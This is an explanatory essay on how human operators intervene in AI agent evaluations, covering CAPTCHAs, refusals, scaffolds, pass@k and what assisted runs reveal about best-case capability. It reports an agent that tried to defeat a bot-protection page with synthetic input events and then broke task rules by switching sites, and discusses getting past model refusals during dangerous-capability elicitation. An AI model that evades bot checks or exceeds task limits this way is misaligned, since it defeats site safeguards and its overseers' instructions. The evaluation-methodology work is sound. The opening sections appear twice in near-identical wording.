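# Human intervention in AI agent evaluations: what it shows about best-case capability, and why it does not scale to large benchmarks

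## How AI agents are tested, with and without human help

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. Researchers usually test an agent by giving it a task to do alone, and a program grades the result. In fewer tests, a person watches the run and steps in when something unrelated to the test blocks the agent. Evaluators use this human intervention to find out what the agent can do once the obstacle is gone.

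A browser agent might be asked to find the cheapest hotel in Houston on Expedia from 8 to 12 August. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on tasks of this kind, and used Expedia because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software) reliably blocked the agents there. Even an agent that could enter the city and dates, sort by price and read off the first result would never reach the search form. It would return no hotel and score zero, the same score as an agent that could not sort a list of hotels.

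The hotel example assumes that the agent is able to do the task, which real logs rarely establish. In one run printed in *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, the agent had to apply for a rental on the property site Zillow. By its nineteenth turn it had correctly identified a bot-protection page. It sent synthetic touch and mouse events to the page, without effect, then went to another rental site, got as far as the search box and went idle. The judge recorded a failure. The bot check stopped the agent on Zillow, but the log doesn't show whether the agent would have finished the application without it, and the agent broke the task's rules anyway by switching sites.

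### Inside an unassisted run

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The Expedia study uses a scaffold called BrowserUse. At each step, BrowserUse gives the model the task, a record of earlier steps, the current web address, the open tabs and a numbered list of the elements on the page. Models that can process images also get a screenshot with the numbers drawn on it. The model returns an assessment of its previous goal, a note of its progress, its next goal and the actions to take, such as clicking an element by number, typing text, scrolling or opening a tab. BrowserUse carries out the actions, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task as complete. A CAPTCHA can break this loop because the pieces of the puzzle may not be elements that the agent can click.

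An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested the same models on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published computational research. They ran each model once with a specialised scaffold and once with a general-purpose one. The models scored higher with the specialised scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons.

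A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually graded automatically and reported as one score. WebVoyager, a common benchmark for web agents, has 643 tasks on 15 websites. Some automatic graders compare the agent's answer with a stored reference answer. Coding benchmarks run tests on the agent's code. Where neither is practical, a second language model acts as judge. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), WebVoyager's official script shows the judge the last 15 screenshots and counts a missing answer as a failure.

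On the leaderboard that Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues built, a researcher starts an evaluation with one command. The harness, the program that administers the test, sets up a separate container or virtual machine for each task and copies in the files. It passes the task to the agent through a single function that returns an answer. The agent works until it answers or runs out of time. The harness then saves the record, shuts the machine down, grades the answer and adds it to the total. The team completed 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, using hundreds of machines in parallel to cut the time from weeks to hours. An agent's unassisted score is the share of tasks it completes in this way, with no human acting between start and grading.

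That single score leaves out much of what happened during a run. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. If an agent hits a rate limit (a provider's cap on requests) and fails silently, the framework records a wrong answer, even though the infrastructure caused the failure. To tell such cases apart, someone has to read the log, the full record of the agent's messages, actions and results.

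Because logs are long, the leaderboard team used a language-model tool to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks for barriers such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a blocked software package. The tool found at least one barrier in 56% of failed tasks on AssistantBench (web research), 44% on SciCode (scientific programming) and 40% on CORE-Bench. I would not read these figures as the share of failures that a helper could have turned into successes.

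## How AI agents are tested, with and without human help

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps towards a goal. Researchers usually test agents by giving them a task, letting them work alone, and grading the result with a program. In a smaller set of tests, a person watches the run and steps in when something unrelated to the test blocks the agent. Evaluators use this human intervention to find out what an agent can do once the obstacle is gone.

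A browser agent might be asked to find the cheapest hotel in Houston on Expedia from 8 to 12 August. Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) studied agents on tasks like this in *BrowserArena*, and they chose Expedia because a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software) reliably blocked their agents there. An agent that could enter the city and dates, sort by price and read off the first result would never reach the search form, so it would return no hotel and score zero, the same score as an agent that couldn't sort a list of hotels.

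The hotel example assumes that the agent has the ability, which real logs rarely establish. In one run printed in *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, the agent had to apply for a rental on the property site Zillow. By its nineteenth turn it had correctly identified a bot-protection page. It sent synthetic touch and mouse events to the page, without effect, then went to another rental site, got as far as the search box and went idle. The judge recorded a failure. The bot check stopped the agent on Zillow, but the log does not show whether the agent would otherwise have finished the application. The agent also broke the rules of the task by switching sites.

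### Inside an unassisted run

An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The Expedia study used a scaffold called BrowserUse. At each step, BrowserUse gives the model the task, a record of earlier steps, the current web address, the open tabs and a numbered list of the elements on the page. Models that can process images also get a screenshot with the numbers drawn on it. The model responds with an assessment of whether it met its previous goal, a note of its progress, its next goal and the actions to take, such as clicking an element by number, typing text, scrolling or opening a tab. BrowserUse carries out the actions, and the loop repeats until the model marks the task as complete. A CAPTCHA can break this loop because the pieces of the puzzle may not be elements that the agent can click.

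A score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with both a specialised and a general-purpose scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of computational research papers. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks. Usually a program grades the agent's results and combines them into one score. WebVoyager, a common benchmark for web agents, has 643 tasks on 15 websites. Some automatic graders compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. Coding benchmarks run tests on the code the agent wrote. Other benchmarks use a second language model as a judge. According to *Back to Basics* (2026), WebVoyager's official script shows the judge the last 15 screenshots and counts a missing answer as a failure.

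The leaderboard that Kapoor, Stroebl and their co-authors built tests agents without human help once a researcher has typed a single command. The harness, which is the program that administers the test, sets up a separate container or virtual machine for each task and copies in the files. It then calls the agent through a single function that takes the task and returns an answer. The agent works until it answers or runs out of time. The harness saves the record, shuts the machine down, grades the answer and adds it to the total. An agent's unassisted score is the share of tasks it completes in this way, with no human acting between start and grading. The team did 21,730 of these runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, and cut the time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of machines in parallel.

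That one number leaves out much of what happened in a run. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. If an agent hits a rate limit (a provider's cap on requests) and fails silently, the framework records a wrong answer, even though the infrastructure is at fault. To tell such cases apart, someone has to read the log, the full record of the agent's messages, actions and results in a run.

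Because logs are long, the leaderboard team used a language-model tool to search 1,634 of them, from three benchmarks, for barriers such as a crashed browser, a missing file or an unavailable software package. The tool found at least one barrier in 56% of failed tasks on AssistantBench (web research), 44% on SciCode (scientific programming) and 40% on CORE-Bench. A helper might not have been able to rescue all of these tasks. Barriers also appeared in 28% of the SciCode runs that the team counted as successes, and the team cannot tell whether fixing a barrier would have led to success or just exposed the next error. To find out, they would have to restore each run at the point of failure, correct the fault and let the agent continue, which they did not have the resources to do. A person who clears obstacles during a run is doing something close to that experiment.

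Most testers of web agents do not let a human step in. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven published WebVoyager results. In three, a CAPTCHA counts as a failure by the agent, and for the other eight, the handling is unknown. *Back to Basics* removed 43 tasks before scoring because their sites were blocked, and warns that its numbers are not comparable with results on the full set. Akkil and colleagues' rules for their own 535-task version let a human step in, but only for a CAPTCHA on a website that the task needs.

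The operator is the person who watches a run and may act in it. An intervention is any human action during the run that changes what the agent can do next. An assisted success is a task that the agent completes in a run with at least one intervention.

### From question-and-answer tests to open-world evaluations

Human interventions are rare in benchmarks but common in a newer kind of test. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) ranks tests on a range of five levels, with this newer kind at the far end and question-and-answer tests such as MMLU and GPQA at the near end. Question-and-answer tests often use multiple choice, which makes them easy to grade but unlike what users ask of a model. Open-ended chat benchmarks such as WildBench capture more nuance but are still limited to short exchanges.

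The third level is the first to test agents, using benchmarks such as SWE-bench (fixing real software issues) and WebArena (tasks on mock websites), which record only whether the agent succeeded. Even that result can be misleading, since project maintainers would reject many SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. The fourth level adds log analysis, but the tasks are still predefined and mostly run in a sandbox, a closed environment the evaluator controls. The fifth level consists of open-world evaluations, in which evaluators run long, realistic tasks once or a few times, allow human intervention, and study the logs closely.

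To decide whether a test belongs at that last level, Kapoor, Kirgis and their co-authors look at five dimensions.

| Dimension | Typical benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Sandbox | Live users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks of human work, in many interdependent steps |
| Number of tasks | A large suite | One task, or few enough to inspect each closely |
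| Human intervention | Setting up the environment at most | Operators may clear incidental obstacles during the run |
| Method of evaluation | One aggregate metric | In-depth analysis of logs |

No single row determines where an evaluation falls on the range. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler took place in a sandbox, but it was still one long task that people assessed qualitatively. The same tasks can also fall at different points on the range depending on who or what grades them. OpenAI designed GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, for expert human graders, which puts it near the open-world end, but many published results come from a version that a language model grades.

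The fourth row is a loose category, because open-world evaluations permit human intervention but quite a few never use it. In their main text, Kapoor and colleagues describe Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream of a model playing a video game, as a run with human intervention. However, their survey table lists the human role as "setup-only", and it gives the same label to four more of the ten evaluations it covers.

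### What unblocking is not

People also step into the work of AI systems for reasons that have little to do with measuring best-case ability.

One is safety, where a person must approve an agent's actions and can refuse in order to prevent harm. An operator, by contrast, removes obstacles so that the test can continue. A single approval can serve both purposes. When Kapoor, Kirgis and their co-authors had an agent publish an app on Apple's App Store, it needed their approval before the public release. They describe that approval as a final guardrail and also list it among the run's interventions. The listing is correct because the approval changed what the agent could do next, but it is not evidence of a gap in the agent's skill.

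Uplift studies measure how much AI improves a human's work. Researchers usually give an AI system to one group of people, withhold it from another and compare how well each group does the task. In an assisted run, the agent does the task with human help, which evaluators want to keep small and record.

Developers also collect human feedback to train models. People rate or correct a model's outputs, and training adjusts the model so that later outputs fit those judgements better. Solving a CAPTCHA for an agent affects only that run and doesn't change the model. Some feedback neither trains the model nor helps the agent during a run. In the BrowserArena study, users marked each step of finished runs as correct or incorrect, and Anupam and colleagues used the marks to find recurring failures. Those runs were still unassisted, because the feedback came after they had ended.

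### The argument for intervening

Kapoor and colleagues argue for letting an operator help an agent during testing, but only in small studies. Their argument has four premises and two conclusions.

1. For early warning, the question is what agents can do at best. A capability that appears today only under favourable conditions may soon be widespread, and policymakers and companies need time to prepare. An average over hundreds of tasks answers a different question. The effort to get a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and what it aims at is best-case performance, often loosely termed an "upper bound".

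2. Some failures come from incidental obstacles. The ability that an evaluation is meant to measure is its construct, and an incidental obstacle stops the agent without being part of the construct. Policy refusals, CAPTCHAs and infrastructure faults are the standard examples. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of web agents on live sites, gives a sense of scale: in 16 of 100 tasks the site was unreachable from the testers' network. In 13 the stored reference answer was out of date or used a different definition, which is a fault in the grading and not something that an operator could clear from the agent's path.

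3. A human can remove these obstacles without doing the work being tested. In the App Store run the construct was the ability to take an app through Apple's submission process. Apple deliberately blocks software from approving a two-factor login, so a person had to do it, and the forms, the privacy policy and the submission remained the agent's job. The evaluators kept a separate tally of avoidable interventions, meaning help that was needed because of the agent's own shortcoming and not because of a rule or a fault outside it.

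So assisted runs can reveal ability that unassisted scores hide.

4. Removing obstacles by hand takes human attention in every run. Somebody has to notice that the agent is stuck, judge whether the obstacle is incidental, clear it and write down what they did. The next model to take the test will need the same again. In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this "impractical for 100s of benchmark tasks each time they are run".

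So the method suits small samples only.

The paper also gives cost as a separate reason for small samples. The C compiler cost about $20,000 and the App Store run about $1,000, which makes such experiments too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, with or without an operator. The fourth premise concerns only human attention, so it applies to cheap tasks as well. A hotel search may cost very little to run, but it still needs a person if a CAPTCHA blocks it.

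## What an assisted run can show about the limits of an agent

The argument for intervening assumes that early warning depends on what agents can do at best. A successful assisted run gives only a lower bound on the most an agent could achieve under any conditions. If an agent publishes an app after an operator approves a login, then it can publish an app with that help, and it may be able to do harder tasks as well. Evaluators often call the best case an "upper bound", which wrongly suggests that an assisted run finds the limit of an agent's ability.

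Kapoor and colleagues use "upper bound" loosely to mean what an agent can accomplish with enough resources to get around incidental failures, in contrast to its average performance. It is the best performance evaluators have seen so far, and a later run can exceed it.

For some purposes, a lower bound on capability is enough. By July 2026, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes these results as "an existence proof". One valid example shows that such a contribution is possible, however many failures came before it. Similarly, for an app store worried about automated spam, a single approved app shows that an agent can get through review.

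People who must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release need a strict upper bound on what anyone will be able to get it to do. A list of successes can't establish that bound, and neither can failures. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four agents on 12 tasks, from finding a password in a file system to running a phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest ones. The team still warned that its results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", since other people could train the model further, write a better scaffold or build it new tools.

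The team belonged to METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to beat the score. This gives other people a claim they can refute, though it doesn't prove an upper bound on the model's performance.

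### Five quantities behind "best case"

Discussions of what an agent can do at best often run together several quantities that evaluators obtain in different ways.

| Quantity | Attempts at each task | Scaffold and settings | Human help during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | One, or the mean of several | Fixed | None |
| pass@k | k, of which at least one must succeed | Fixed | None |
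| Score after better elicitation | Usually one | Improved | None |
| Assisted success | Usually one | Fixed | At least one intervention |
| Ceiling | Any number | The best possible | Whatever the definition allows |

Nobody can measure the ceiling, because nobody can try every prompt, scaffold and budget. The ceiling also depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. A model's ceiling is at least as high as that of an agent that uses the model with a particular scaffold, since someone could put the model in a better scaffold.

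Published figures sometimes mix these quantities. In an older test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 hard mathematics problems through OpenAI's web app and six on Epoch's own scaffold. The two runs solved eight different problems between them, and Epoch reported that total as the model's pass@2, although it reflects a change of scaffold as well as a second try.

### What repeated attempts can show

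Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts (p = 0.05) will probably succeed at least once in 20 attempts (k = 20). The probability that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so pass@20 is about 64%.

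The same arithmetic applies if 20 teams make one attempt each. If only the successful teams publish, readers see a success but not the failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about AI results in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not." They describe the announced solutions as a numerator without a denominator.

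Even without selective reporting, one success in one run provides little information about the success rate p. The standard one-sided 95% lower limit on p is the lowest value at which the observed result would still have a 5% chance of occurring. A single attempt succeeds with probability p, so the limit after one success in one attempt is 5%. For n successes in n attempts, the limit is the nth root of 0.05, which is 37% after three successes and 55% after five.

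The pass@k formula needs more care on a whole benchmark, because p differs from task to task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The coding model DeepSWE-preview, in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If it had that chance on every task, it would solve 88% of them at least once in five attempts. The measured pass@5 was 52.9%, because retries help only on tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

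Bjarnason and colleagues pair pass@k with a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a single task, it equals p^k, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that pass@k measures whether an agent can succeed by retrying after a failure, while pass^k measures whether its success is consistently reproducible.

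Retries are a poor substitute for an operator when the same obstacle blocks every attempt. If a CAPTCHA always stops the agent, its chance of success on each attempt is zero, so pass@k is zero for any k. An operator who solves the CAPTCHA can raise that chance. But clearing obstacles doesn't make an agent's reasoning more consistent, and if it reasons well on some attempts and badly on others, more attempts would reveal more of what it can do. An evaluator who wants to measure best-case capability may therefore need both an operator and repeated attempts.

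### Higher scores with no operator

Larger budgets and better software can also raise a score without human intervention. FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom introduced in September 2026, has 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check. In the benchmark run, each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

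Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied agent configurations. Across all attempts it resolved five.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run had already resolved the two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra resolves every time. Each success on the other three cost more than $300, which suggests that the larger budget helped more than the extra attempts. But the budget, the configuration and the number of attempts all varied, so the data do not show how much each contributed. For the same reason, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that the five resolved conjectures are not a benchmark score and that the model's score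 remains 3%.

An accident in the benchmark run shows that the score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the harness calculated its costs at a cheaper model's rates, and attempts that should have stopped at $300 spent up to $572. In one, the agent disproved conjecture no. 1 for $405. Adamczewski and Bloom excluded that result from the score because it was over the limit. With a $500 limit, the run would have scored three.

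The extra successes were expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per resolved conjecture. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per resolved conjecture, although some of that money went on resolving the same conjectures again. The model failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 other conjectures. Each of these had only two to five attempts, and even five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 45%, so the results don't rule out a fair chance of success on any particular one. The average success rate across all 56, though, was probably below 2%.

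More than five of the problems turned out to be solvable. By 29 October 2026, the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed solutions to 17 of the 68. Many came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. The list includes solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so it doesn't show the most that the model Epoch tested could solve. But the later solutions show why a total from one set of attempts is a bad guide to what will remain unsolved.

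On ARC-AGI-3, changing the software around the model had a larger effect. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent must work out for itself, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit the context window. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

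Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. With both at the maximum setting, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, and the higher score cost less to achieve ($17,332 against $26,098). With reasoning set to "none", the Provider Adapter still reached 96.7%.

An earlier test by OpenAI explains much of the difference. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest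 in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest the same thing.

ARC Prize considers the lower score valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter is the better test of best-case capability. An agent that loses track of its earlier steps may need reminders from an operator in one scaffold and none in another, so an evaluator who hasn't tried the better scaffold cannot tell whether the operator's help was necessary.

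### Failure despite help

An agent working without help may fail because it lacks an ability, hits an incidental obstacle or has a bad run. If it still fails after an operator clears every incidental obstacle, that is stronger evidence of a missing ability than an unassisted failure, though it could still be a bad run.

Some invented numbers show how much stronger. Suppose an evaluator thinks an agent is equally likely to have or lack an ability. An agent with the ability succeeds 40% of the time alone, because obstacles often stop it, and 90% of the time with help. An agent without it never succeeds alone, but succeeds 20% of the time with help because operators sometimes accidentally do part of the work.

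In this example, an unassisted failure lowers the probability that the agent has the ability from 50% to 38%, and an assisted failure lowers it to 11%. An unassisted success makes the ability certain, while an assisted success raises its probability only to 82%. More generous help makes a failure more informative and a success less so. If help never let an agent without the ability succeed, an assisted success would be as good evidence of the ability as an unassisted one, so it matters a great deal what the operator is allowed to do.

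In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues recorded an early case of an agent failing despite human help. A bug in their browsing tool stopped the agent from typing into a page element outside the visible window. A person scrolled the page so that the typing worked, but the agent still did not complete the task, so the bug cannot have been the only obstacle. In another run, a person ended a browsing session that had reached a CAPTCHA, and the agent tried other approaches and failed. That case is much weaker evidence, because the person did not solve the CAPTCHA and the agent never got past it.

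METR's guidelines apply similar reasoning to whole sets of tasks. Evaluators first fix what METR calls "spurious" failures, such as software bugs and refusals that a little extra training would remove. They can correct the fault and run the task again, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success, which assumes that nothing later in the task would have stopped the agent. They try to reduce the remaining "real" failures on practice tasks, but leave them uncorrected on the final test. The failures that remain are METR's best evidence of a limit. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

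A single failed assisted run is weak evidence that an agent lacks an ability, because it is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 95%, just as a single success is compatible with a rate as low as 5%. The operator may have missed an obstacle, and a larger budget or a better scaffold might have changed the result, as with Erdős conjecture no. 1 and the ARC-AGI-3 games. To argue that the ability is missing, an evaluator needs several failed attempts and logs in which the agent fails at the skill being tested.

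### Best-case results and ordinary use

Critics of best-case results object that readers take them to describe ordinary use. The technology news site TNW gives an example in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. After GPT-6 Astra launched, its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 circulated widely beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and that difference accounted for much of the apparent jump between the models. TNW had also compared the two scores in its own launch coverage.

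An assisted success shows that an agent completed a task once with an operator available to help, but an ordinary user wants to know how often it will work unsupervised. Each time the operator fixes a step the agent would have failed, the gap widens between the agent's success rate with help and its success rate alone.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between being able to do something and doing it dependably. It divides reliability into four parts: consistency (whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated attempts), robustness (whether it copes with faults and reworded instructions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm it does when it breaks a rule). Across 15 models tested on two benchmarks, reliability improved far less than accuracy over 24 months of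 model releases.

They measure robustness to faults by injecting problems such as tool timeouts, then dividing the agent's accuracy under those conditions by its normal accuracy. A dependable agent retries or finds another route. If the operator deals with the fault in an assisted run, evaluators don't see whether the agent could have done so itself.

Consistency can also be misleading on its own and is useful only alongside the success rate. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. The result is 0 when the agent succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time scores 0.81 because it almost always fails.

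This evidence slightly weakens premise 1, the case for best-case results as an early warning. If reliability improves slowly, the time between a first success and routine use could be long, and policymakers can't estimate it from a single assisted run.

Low reliability matters less when someone can easily tell successes from failures and discard the failures. A mathematician can run 20 attempts at a conjecture and keep the one that the Lean checker accepts. A spammer can submit many apps and ignore the rejections. In both cases a 5% success rate may be enough, and pass@k is close to what the person will get, so it makes sense to measure the best case. The best case is a poor guide for a traveller whose agent books 19 wrong flights before the right one.

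Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single success may show that a task is feasible without revealing much about a typical attempt. They recommend that evaluators report costs and, where practical, add success per dollar or pass@k for a large k. Rabanser and colleagues' measures would cover what these figures leave out. Clear labels would also help. ARC Prize now publishes both harness scores on its leaderboard and marks which conditions produced each.

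Most of these figures require repeated runs, and open-world evaluations usually have only one. To show with 95% confidence that an agent can publish an app more than half the time, evaluators would need five successes in five attempts. The App Store run cost roughly $1,000, so five attempts would cost about $5,000 and require an operator on call for each. The result would still be a success rate for the agent with help.

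## Which obstacles a human operator may remove

An assisted success is good evidence only if the operator left the tested work to the agent. According to premises 2 and 3 of the argument for intervening, some obstacles are incidental and a person can clear them without doing the agent's job. Whether each premise is true depends on the construct, the ability the evaluator wants to measure.

A person can solve the CAPTCHA on Expedia without helping an agent compare hotel prices, so the CAPTCHA is incidental to an evaluation of that skill. It is central to an evaluation of whether the agent can use the web alone, because an agent working alone has to deal with whatever obstacles it meets on websites.

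Whether an operator may help an agent past changes to a website also depends on the benchmark. In most benchmarks on live sites, a redesigned page just makes results hard to compare. But *TimeWarp* (2026) measures how well web agents cope with such changes, so an operator who guided the agent around a redesign would spoil the test.

An obstacle is incidental to a construct if someone could remove it without supplying any of the ability under test. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators explicitly state the construct and the claims that would follow from a success. They blame unclear constructs for much of the confusion about earlier open-world evaluations. Reactions to Anthropic's C compiler, for example, split between people impressed that agents had done months of engineering in days and people who compared the result with the work of a competent compiler engineer. Evaluators should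 write the construct down before the run starts, because afterwards they may be tempted to call whatever stopped the agent incidental.

### Four questions for the operator

An operator can settle most cases by asking four questions.

1. What is the construct? "Can the agent use Expedia?" leaves the status of the CAPTCHA open. "Can the agent find the cheapest hotel once Expedia has let it in?" settles it.
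2. Would a competent person doing the same job face the obstacle? People who browse the web deal with cookie banners, confusing menus and lost passwords. They never hit a model provider's rate limit.
3. Would clearing the obstacle supply any of the knowledge or judgement under test?
4. Would the obstacle disappear in deployment? If users will already be logged in when they hand a task to the agent, a login page in the test is an accident of the test.

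The third question matters most. If the answer is yes, the operator should leave the obstacle alone. If the answer is no, the obstacle is incidental if a person wouldn't face it or deployment would remove it. If a person would face it and it would remain in deployment, dealing with it is an ordinary part of the job, and the construct should include it unless the evaluator has explicitly ruled it out.

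CAPTCHAs show why the questions can't be applied mechanically. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can solve CAPTCHAs, explains that a website may add one when traffic looks like an automated crawler. A person searching for a hotel would therefore see fewer CAPTCHAs than an agent would, and they are supposed to be easy for people. An operator who solves one doesn't help the agent compare prices. But in deployment the CAPTCHA would be removed only if a user were there to solve it, so the evaluator has to say whether the test represents deployment with a user present.

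### Eight hard cases

Suppose an evaluation is meant to measure whether an agent can complete and submit a grant application on a funder's website, using the applicant's documents, while the applicant is available to answer messages.

| Obstacle | Would a competent person face it? | Would clearing it supply tested ability? | Would deployment remove it? | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
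| The model refuses part of the task on policy grounds | No | Yes, if the operator does that part | Depends on the version of the model | Record the refusal, or test a version that does not refuse |
| The model provider's rate limit halts the run | No | No | Usually | Wait, or raise the limit |
| The site texts a login code to the applicant | Yes, and would ask for the code | No | Yes, the applicant would supply it | Give the code when the agent asks |
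| The evaluators' virtual machine crashes | No | No | Usually | Restart it |
| The agent loses track of a password in its instructions | Yes | Yes, keeping track of materials | No | Leave it, or record the help as avoidable |
| The instructions do not say which of two grants to apply for | Yes, and would ask | Yes, unless the agent asks | No | Answer if the agent asks |
| The agent keeps resubmitting a form that the site rejects | Yes, but would notice | Yes, noticing the problem | No | Leave it |
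| The deadline passes | Yes | Yes, if the agent was slow | No | Correct the task if the deadline passed before the run, otherwise record a failure |

In the login case, the operator should wait for the agent to ask. If the operator enters the code early, nobody can tell whether the agent would have recognised that it needed a person. In *AgentBay* (2025), a system that lets people take over from agents, the agent has no access to the user's passwords for security reasons, so a handover at the login page is a normal part of using it. Some benchmarks avoid the problem. *CAP* (2026), which has 420 tasks on 108 websites, leaves out any task that involves private account data, real payments or serious side effects. This makes the benchmark safer and easier to repeat, but it does not test what an agent would do after logging in.

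If an agent lacks a password because the evaluators never supplied it, the set-up is at fault and they can correct it. If they did supply it, the agent has failed to keep track of information over a long task, and a grant applicant would expect an assistant to keep track of it.

Ambiguous instructions are common in web benchmarks. One WebVoyager task tells the agent to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, although the author only wanted it to find one. Akkil and colleagues changed the wording to "find" in their version. A question in *WebFovea* has different answers for global warming potential over 20 years and over 100 years. Evaluators can fix such wording before a run without helping the agent, but an operator who volunteers the intended meaning during the run does some of the interpretation for the agent.

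Some tasks also become impossible to complete as written because their dates have passed. More than 75 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks contain fixed dates, many of them now in the past. Akkil and colleagues replaced the dates with relative ones, such as a hotel stay that begins 20 days after the test. The relative dates need a consistent rule, because a date further ahead makes the task harder if the agent has to click through a calendar month by month.

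### Refusals and the difference between "can" and "will"

When a customer asks for something the model can do, the released version will often do it, but a model that refuses a task may still be capable of it.

METR asks evaluators to fix ethical refusals because someone else could probably remove them with a little fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples), for instance if the developer published the model, a thief copied it or the developer's own staff modified it. Even when none of this is likely, METR considers it hard to put an upper bound on what users of a widely available model might achieve with clever prompts. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability when the aim is to assess how dangerous it could be. But a company deciding whether to buy access to the released version needs results that include refusals, because they are part of how that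 version behaves.

Operators also have few good ways to clear a refusal. If an agent declines to write a phishing email and the operator writes it instead, the run no longer tests whether the model can write one. Testing a version trained not to refuse would be better. METR's option of counting a run with a refusal as a success is hard to justify when the agent refuses at the first step, since it has shown none of the ability being tested.

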